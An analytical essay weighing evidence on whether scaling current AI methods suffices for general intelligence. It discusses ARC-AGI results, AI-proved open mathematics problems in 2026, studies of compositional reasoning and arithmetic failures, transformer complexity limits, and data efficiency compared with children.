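The later successes are more informative, but they count for less because companies may have trained the models on similar tasks. To use invented numbers, someone in March 2026 might have given models a 50% chance of matching human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 within a year if scaling suffices, and a 20% chance if an ingredient is missing. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raise the belief that scaling suffices from 50% to 71%. If there is also an even chance that companies train on similar games, and such training succeeds 70% of the time under either hypothesis, the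 two probabilities become 60% and 45%, the ratio falls to 1.3, and success raises the belief only to 57%.

The evidence counts much more strongly against one version of the missing-ingredient hypothesis, which holds that neural networks cannot work out unfamiliar rules from a little experience. If that were true, no amount of practice on other games should have let them learn the secret games in fewer moves than people need. A critic can still hold that models learn rules only in small, tidy worlds, or that they cannot come up with new ideas. ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format with fixed goals, and that passing it is not proof of AGI.

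First-attempt scores on a new family of tasks, released after the models' training ended, would separate these explanations much better. Models that adapt well should do about as well as an average person straight away. If practice explains their success, they should fail at first, and scores should climb only after companies train newer models on similar tasks. Testers could also check the effects of memory and search by running each model with and without its company's memory settings and at several levels of compute. Ideally, the designers would not try the tasks on any model beforehand, so they could not select the ones that models fail.

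The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will require people and models to invent ideas as well as apply known ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 finished training before anyone outside the Foundation could see its tasks. If either model does well on the first day, using only the general harness its company offers everyone, the result will be strong evidence of real adaptation, because the Foundation will have been looking for tasks such models fail. For the same reason, a low score should change beliefs much less.

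## Open problems in mathematics solved by AI

Nobody knows the solution to an open problem in mathematics, so a model that solves one can't have memorised the answer. By contrast, the designers of ARC's games know how to win them, and developers can train models on similar ones. AI systems solved many open problems in 2026, including some of the most famous. These results bear directly on the old criticism that language models only rearrange what they have read.

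### The criticism before 2026

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that these models string words together according to how words usually combine, without any reference to meaning.

Dwarkesh Patel made the criticism testable. In August 2023 he asked Dario Amodei why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice some, such as an existing drug that should treat another disease. Amodei answered partly that the models were not skilled enough yet. Discoveries were unlikely in 2023 whether the models lacked an ingredient or were just not skilled enough, so the absence of discoveries was only weak evidence of a missing ingredient.

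In his July 2025 exchange with Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski said that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually wrote a plausible proof with a basic error, often assuming what it was supposed to prove. He said newer models made the same errors, but the errors were harder to spot. One explanation he considered was that models interpolate well between textbook examples but extrapolate badly beyond them.

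Another, more generous participant in that debate suggested that models could work towards the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. In principle this includes all mathematics that can be proved from accepted axioms, but the practical question was how far from known results a model could get.

### The unit distance problem

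In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

A rescaled grid gives more pairs. On a grid of whole-number points, 12 points lie at a distance of 5 from any given point, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If the grid shrinks until 5 becomes 1, every point far enough from the edge has 12 neighbours one unit away, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Rescaling from other distances can give more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of *n* points could do much better. For any δ above zero, he expected the largest possible number of pairs to be below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough.

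An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that for some fixed δ and infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The proof starts from the old idea of treating the point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 factorises as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and regrouping the factors of 25 gives 3 + 4*i*, 5 and 3 − 4*i*. Rotating these three numbers by multiples of a right angle gives the 12 neighbours. The model replaced this system with more complicated ones whose richer symmetries create many more differences of length one. It used established results from algebraic number theory, including infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich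 theory, to prove that suitable systems exist.

Number theorists already knew these tools but were surprised that the tools had anything to do with distances in a plane. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Several experts said that a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically richer. Even so, this was the kind of discovery Patel had asked about, a new connection between two things people already knew. Human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

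OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added software for searching through proof strategies. The result therefore can't be attributed to a specialised mathematical system, and is evidence about current AI methods.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible locally, because nearby points always go to different places. The conjecture was that the whole map must then be reversible too, so that no two points end up in the same place.

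On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer and note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

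(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm this in a few minutes.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why the map is hard to find. Its three polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, but three general polynomials of this degree in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao concludes that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

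Mathematicians have since found a geometric reason it works. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic one. Multiplying the two factors back together is therefore a three-to-one map. The map is still locally reversible if the two factors share no root, because after a small change it is still clear which roots belong to which factor. It is still surprising that a particular three-dimensional slice of these pairs can be relabelled, using polynomials, as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

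The counterexample was not common knowledge in the training data. A day or two after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians used to believe about the conjecture, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook 2026).

### From single results to hundreds

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Computer-checked proofs accompany 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

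One of the solved problems is whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. In 1970, mathematicians proved that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but they could not extend the proof to fractions because they could not define the whole numbers within the fractions in the way it required. The model proved that no algorithm can do it for fractions either, using a method that does not need this definition.

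Later that month OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) traces this type of theory to a 1954 paper by Yang and Mills; physicists use it to describe the strong nuclear force. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open.

In November, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits as tightly as possible how far the count of prime numbers departs from its predicted value. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says that he guided Claude to the right setting by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. Because of his guidance, the proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit distance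 result is.

Famous examples can mislead, because people seldom hear about the problems AI failed to solve. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reduces this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. How often papers mention a problem is only a rough guide to its difficulty, but it doesn't depend on whether the problem suits AI.

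### Search, borrowed work and hype

One way to discount these results is to attribute them to heavy search, in which a model tries huge numbers of candidates until a checker accepts one. Someone who believed this in April 2026 should have expected AI to succeed mostly at finding counterexamples, which are often quick to check, and to need enormous amounts of compute. The summer's results fit those expectations fairly well. Besides the unit distance and Jacobian results, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* lists two more conjectures announced false in the last days of July, one of them 153 years old.

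It fits the autumn's results poorly. Only 78 of October's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took, on average, as much compute as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI says almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

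The clearest case of heavy search is OpenAI's September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an external force. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, reports that the proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. Even this search can't have been blind, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. A model that finds a long proof must be good at judging which steps are promising, an ability Demski's models had lacked.

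When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5%. OpenAI's 372 results in October came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. The model was therefore far from reliable, but this doesn't support the claim that models cannot go beyond their training data, since one real success is enough to refute that claim.

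Borrowed human work explains some results better than others. A committee of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate David Gross, reviewed the Yang–Mills proof and found that it did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). They also found OpenAI's formal theorem a bit too weak to establish the announced result, so they devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The Navier–Stokes proof has a similar history. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) summarises a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related equations with Alpöge and credited the basic ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

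Torres relays a report that the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe OpenAI's model learned from their private ChatGPT discussions of a group theory problem that it later solved. If so, the model's solution is contaminated even though no solution had been published. An "open" problem can also have a forgotten solution. Scientific American reported that most of AI's early help with the hundreds of problems Erdős left behind was a kind of literature search.

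If AI solved these problems only by borrowing existing ideas, it should mainly have finished what people had nearly finished. Anyone who knew the earlier work would then have considered the Navier–Stokes result fairly likely. They would have considered the unit distance result very unlikely, because people had made essentially no improvement on Erdős's construction in almost 80 years. Borrowing an idea can also take insight. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick from his own papers in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls the solutions "deeply creative".

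Gebru and Bender returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), which argues that the summer's mathematical results proved less novel than they looked once experts examined them, and that companies use words like "superintelligence" to make their products seem powerful. The companies do have a motive to exaggerate, and the Yang–Mills committee's findings show why outside review is needed. But if the breakthroughs had been mostly marketing, later claims should also have proved weaker when experts checked them. Instead, within ten weeks of the article, the committee had accepted the Yang–Mills proof, and the volunteers who maintain the Lean proof checker and its mathematical library had verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, outcomes that Gebru and Bender's argument gave no reason to expect.

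### Which critics should change their minds

The view that models can only recall or lightly adapt their training examples has lost nearly all its credibility, because even one result like the unit distance disproof would be extremely unlikely if that view were true.

The effect on the wider dispute is smaller, because hardly anyone expected so much so soon. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus expected a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz. To use invented numbers, a person in April 2026 might have given AI a 3% chance of resolving 30 of the 100 most-discussed problems by the end of the year if scaling suffices. The same person might have given it a 2% chance under versions of the missing-ingredient hypothesis that allow success in mathematics, and 0.01% under the version that allows only recall. If the recall version had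 30% of the missing-ingredient hypothesis's probability, the average chance under that hypothesis is 1.4%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1 in favor of scaling, so a person who started at even odds becomes 68% confident that scaling suffices. The recall version's share of the missing-ingredient hypothesis falls from 30% to about 0.2%.

AI solutions to open math problems barely affect several critics' positions. Sutton had excluded mathematics from his argument, and LeCun's doubts are about the physical world. The solutions are also weak evidence about how much data a model needs, or about how well it does work that no program can check.

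It is harder to say how these results bear on Benson-Tilsen's view that current methods cannot originate concepts, because AI mostly solved problems that people had already stated, in terms they had already defined. For some mathematicians, much of the creative work lies in stating the problems and defining the terms. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls that once he had the right definitions for his best idea, the rest followed "more or less organically".

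On the other hand, hard proofs often need new ideas, and the AI proofs contain some. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in the 372 results could do many new things with them. Benson-Tilsen's prediction that language models would not originate many good concepts will have failed if, in a few years, mathematicians routinely use concepts that first appeared in AI proofs, and not just the theorems.

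### Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test for this gap. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

Discovering general relativity from what was known in 1911 would partly resemble the unit distance proof, because a model would have to combine existing ideas. Einstein had already connected gravity with acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. But nobody had stated a conjecture for the model to prove. It would have to recognize that the existing theory of gravity needed replacing, decide what a better theory should preserve, and arrive at the idea that matter curves space and time. No proof checker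 could confirm the theory. The best available evidence would be a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about since 1859.

Success would be strong evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view, provided the experimenters gave no hints. Avoiding hints is difficult, because a request for a theory of gravity based on curved space would give away the central idea. Later text could also enter the training data through new editions of old books or wrongly dated scans.

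Failure would be much less informative, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's largest models use. In late 2025, researchers in Zurich and Cologne described Ranke-4B, a family of models built for historical research. One was trained on 80 billion tokens of text ending in 1913, about a seventeenth of what Chinchilla used in 2022. A model that small would be unlikely to discover new physics even if its training data included modern textbooks. Benson-Tilsen's proposal to remove angular momentum from a modern model's training data avoids most of this problem, because the model could still learn from nearly everything else.

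## Combining known steps in new ways

Many of the mathematical results of 2026 came from models that combined known ideas in ways nobody had tried. Three years earlier, the best language model could not reliably multiply two three-digit numbers. Many critics took failures like this as a sign that neural networks are bad at compositional reasoning, which means correctly combining known parts or steps in new ways. If this weakness lasted, it would be a good candidate for what keeps current methods from reaching general intelligence, since so much difficult thinking consists of familiar steps in a new order.

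### Systematic thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They explained this by supposing that thoughts are made of parts, as sentences are made of words, and that the mind's rules apply to any part of the right kind.

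A neural network has no such rules built in, and someone could train one to handle the first sentence but not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might handle both, but said it would then only be implementing the rules they had described. They claimed that networks don't guarantee systematic thought, so a network that succeeds does not refute their claim. Researchers can, however, test how often training produces systematic behaviour.

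Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can combine known steps in new ways in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands that a network must translate into actions. "Walk twice", for example, becomes WALK WALK. Networks trained on a random selection of the commands got more than 99% of the others right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on many longer commands about walking, running and looking, but showed them "jump" only by itself. A person would know at once what "jump twice" means, but the best network got only about 1% of the new jumping commands right.

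In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a very different result, which came mainly from changing the training. They trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages. Words had new meanings in each language, so the network had to infer them from a few examples and then combine them. It answered about 82% of questions in unfamiliar languages correctly, compared with 81% for people, and made similar mistakes. The same kind of training also solved SCAN's jumping problem, but it failed completely when the correct output was longer than any in the training data.

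This is good evidence against the claim that networks need built-in symbolic rules, which is one version of the missing-ingredient hypothesis. The failure on longer outputs is harder to dismiss, because the best-known studies of language models found the same weakness.

### Long multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied tasks that require many simple operations in the right order. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but almost none of the five-digit ones. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step.

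Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication and broke each calculation into its intermediate results. The calculations behind a model's correct answers had appeared in its training data much more often than those behind its wrong answers. On one size of problem that the model had not been trained on, 82% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. They concluded that the models were largely matching pieces of familiar calculations instead of applying the rules of multiplication.

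They also argued that errors must build up. Suppose a calculation that is right so far goes wrong at the next step with probability ε, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *c*. After many steps, the probability that it is right approaches:

*c* / (*c* + ε)

If ε is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, this is about 9%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that *c* was very small, because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. But a model that checks its work can recover much more often. If *c* is 50% and ε is still 1%, the probability is 98%. The argument is therefore much weaker for reasoning models, which learn to find and correct their mistakes. LeCun's similar argument about long outputs has the same weakness.

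Reasoning makes a large difference to how well later models multiply. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, but frontier models still can't solve five-digit ones when they answer immediately. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that, on another set of multiplication problems, GPT-5 scored 14.2% with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximum reasoning. More reasoning was not always enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 42.2% at its maximum.

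AI models make mistakes even in addition when the numbers are long enough. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Without code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most mistakes came from lining up the two numbers wrongly or from carrying a 1 incorrectly when a column added up to 9 or 10. The carrying mistakes looked independent of each other, each with about the same probability.

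Some of the other mistakes probably arose because GPT-5's software splits long numbers into groups of three digits before the model processes them. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code, and its remaining mistakes came from not using the code or from copying the result incorrectly. Bie and colleagues doubt that scaling alone will fix the errors in long addition. They may be right, but current AI methods include tools, and running a short program already prevents most of these errors.

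### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

A model may make arithmetic errors and still understand the problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested that understanding more directly, using 100 questions from a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems and 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some models had seen the original questions in training, and that models in general were imitating reasoning they had seen before.

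In a second experiment, the researchers added a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details lowered scores by up to 65%, and even o1-preview's score fell significantly.

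The first result has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not independent. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained four of those eight changes. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant details.

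*QMFOL* (2026) has a similar test that adds up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro got two of 576 problems wrong with no added rules and seven wrong with 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 86% to 77%. Longer text doesn't seem to be the cause, because Qwen3-32B, the model most affected by the added rules, did almost as well as before in a control test of text length.

This result shows that distraction is still a real weakness in some 2026 models but a very small one in at least one other. If the paradigm itself caused the weakness, the models should not differ so much. The result doesn't prove that the best models would pass the original test, because irrelevant rules in a logic problem may be less distracting than that test's five small kiwis.

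### The Tower of Hanoi

The most widely publicised of these studies came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk cannot rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

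Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and their success rate fell to zero with more disks. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote more reasoning at first and then less, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be reaching a fundamental barrier.

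The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen argued that the models had hit their output limits or had stopped early to avoid writing thousands of moves. This explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not those on smaller ones. A solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, and most of the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues added in a revised version of their paper that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves.

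*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks. In another experiment with the same puzzle, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that no answer was cut off for length.

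Lawsen's second objection was correct. Another of Apple's puzzles involved ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who could be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and pointed out that the models had mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

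Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the program is well known, so writing it reveals little about reasoning. That is a fair point about what the test measures, but general intelligence is about the work a system can do, and a person who needed all 32,767 moves would also be wise to write a program.

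Newer models still fail when they have to write every move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once puzzles passed a certain difficulty. The researchers argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests pattern matching.

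Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this argument. As with any chain of steps, the chance of a perfect solution falls exponentially with the number of moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles that number. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time, and nine disks less than 1% of the time. Its success rate appears to collapse even though it is equally accurate on every move. The formula doesn't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Still, a sudden drop in the success rate alone doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning.

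If small, separate errors are the main problem, correcting them should solve much larger puzzles. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

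1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 99% and *k* at 4, a vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A fairly small model without long reasoning was enough. This is strong evidence that a per-step error rate does not put a fixed limit on how long a task a system can complete. It is much weaker evidence that models can plan, because the researchers had divided the task into steps themselves.

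### How much a transformer can compute

These experiments measured what particular models did, while other research examines what any transformer could do, however well trained. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, to produce each token. A layer can do many things at once, but it needs the previous layer's results, so a model that answers immediately can take only a limited number of steps in sequence.

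In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, under a realistic assumption about the precision of the numbers inside the network, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. They include multiplication but probably not keeping track of a shuffle. For example, if five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps, complexity theorists expect that no such circuit can find the final order for lists of every length. That conjecture was unproved when Merrill and Sabharwal published their result.

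Written reasoning lifts the restriction. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap can read the previous order from its own text, so it only has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that the benefit depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any such shuffle. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which includes nearly all the problems that practical algorithms solve.

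More training data cannot remove the limit on immediate answers, but the limit may matter only for very long inputs. A model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps would take only about ten rounds. The limit also doesn't explain the failures at multiplication. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can in principle do all the tasks they tested.

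The later theorem refutes the claim that a transformer cannot carry out long calculations at all. It doesn't show that training will find the right weights, or that a model will produce the right steps for a given problem. Being able to run these algorithms also isn't enough for general intelligence, since any programmable computer with enough memory can run them, including a desktop from the 1980s.

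Training does sometimes produce a method that works on problems larger than those in the training data. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), recurrent networks, an alternative to transformers, learned to use an external memory and could then solve logic problems with 1,000 linked parts, more than any they had trained on. They were much less successful on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

### When a failure is evidence of a limit

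Every model has faults, so finding another is likely whichever hypothesis is true. In an invented example, someone might have given a leading 2025 model an 80% chance of failing a simple puzzle if scaling suffices, and a 90% chance if an ingredient is missing. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so seeing the failure should lower a 50% belief that scaling suffices to only 47%.

Sometimes a reported failure is a testing error. Early versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4, with little reasoning, solved only 7 of 11 problems about exceptions to rules. The model solved all 11 when the test was repeated with better records, and the paper withdrew the claim. A fault in the test harness probably caused the lower score.

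A failure is much stronger evidence of a limit if it persists as models grow, remains when they have tools and time to reason, and follows from a known feature of current methods. Otherwise, the model may have been too small or lacked tools or time, or the cause may be a detail that engineers can fix, such as how software groups digits. Suppose the chance of finding a failure that meets all three conditions is 10% if scaling suffices and 50% if an ingredient is missing. Finding one would lower a 50% belief that scaling suffices to 17%, while a thorough search that found none should raise it from 50% to 64%.

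None of the failures in these studies meets all three conditions. The limit on immediate answers has a proven cause and applies to transformers of any fixed depth, but written reasoning removes it. Mistakes in long calculations have persisted across many models, and a small chance of error at each step explains most of them. Code or voting nearly eliminates these mistakes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, says current models still cannot count robustly, but a line of code can do so. Vahdati and colleagues inferred a basic limit from ARC scores in February 2026, but that inference failed before the year ended.

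Shojaee and colleagues would object to letting models use tools. They compare it to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where the teacher wants to know whether the student understands the method. That is a good reason to test models without tools as well. But most people need paper to multiply five-digit numbers, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

The objection is stronger when someone else has worked out the steps. Lawsen's models could write a famous program, and Meyerson's system received its task in pieces. New proofs by AI are better evidence because the models had to find the steps themselves. But in mathematics, a model can often check each step before continuing. A failure that met all three conditions would be more likely to appear in long, messy work, where nobody has supplied the steps and mistakes can go unnoticed.

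## Learning from few examples and on the job

A person who starts an unfamiliar job usually gets much better at it within a few months. Language models need an enormous amount of text before they are useful, and their weights don't change with experience after training ends. Critics have a stronger case here than with puzzle failures, because this weakness has persisted as models have grown and follows from a known feature of how they work. Some of the people who did most to scale up language models agree that it matters. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

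### How much language a child needs

By about age 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words. This estimate is the basis of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so that is roughly 110,000 words for each word the child hears. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3 in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their figures.

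The comparison leaves out what a child learns from other senses, which LeCun considers more important than text. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason well, so visual data can't explain most of the difference.

Evolution gives children a head start, whereas a model begins with random weights. For this reason, Amodei has described pretraining as something between evolution and learning within a lifetime. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, and Llama 3's training text was roughly 80,000 times larger. The genome is too small to store that much information, but it could encode a very good way of learning, which Byrnes thinks AI lacks.

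The model also learns far more than the child does. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and dialects, and no 13-year-old knows much law, medicine and programming. It would be fairer to ask how much text a model needs to match one child, which BabyLM partly tests.

### What BabyLM has found

BabyLM's main tracks limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants can train on the text ten times and use as much compute as they like. The 2026 competition added a track with English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

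The organisers reported that the winning models of 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests. This counts against the view that neural networks need trillions of words to learn grammar. It doesn't mean that a model can learn everything a teenager knows from 100 million words, because the tests mostly cover grammar and simple understanding, such as choosing the acceptable sentence from a pair.

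Abram Demski changed his mind partly because of BabyLM. He had thought transformers represented human concepts too poorly to reach even GPT-2's command of language with so little data. BabyLM models reached it on small academic budgets, so he thought a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level with a human amount of data. Nobody has done this, and Benson-Tilsen objected when a reader treated the hypothetical result as evidence.

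More compute can make up for some of the missing data. In the 2024 contest, entries that used more compute tended to score higher. Larger models also need less text, but under the Chinchilla formula the reduction is small. To match a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would still need about 320 billion tokens, roughly a fourfold reduction. The gap with children is around 100,000-fold. However, the formula describes ordinary training, and a better training method could reduce the data needed further.

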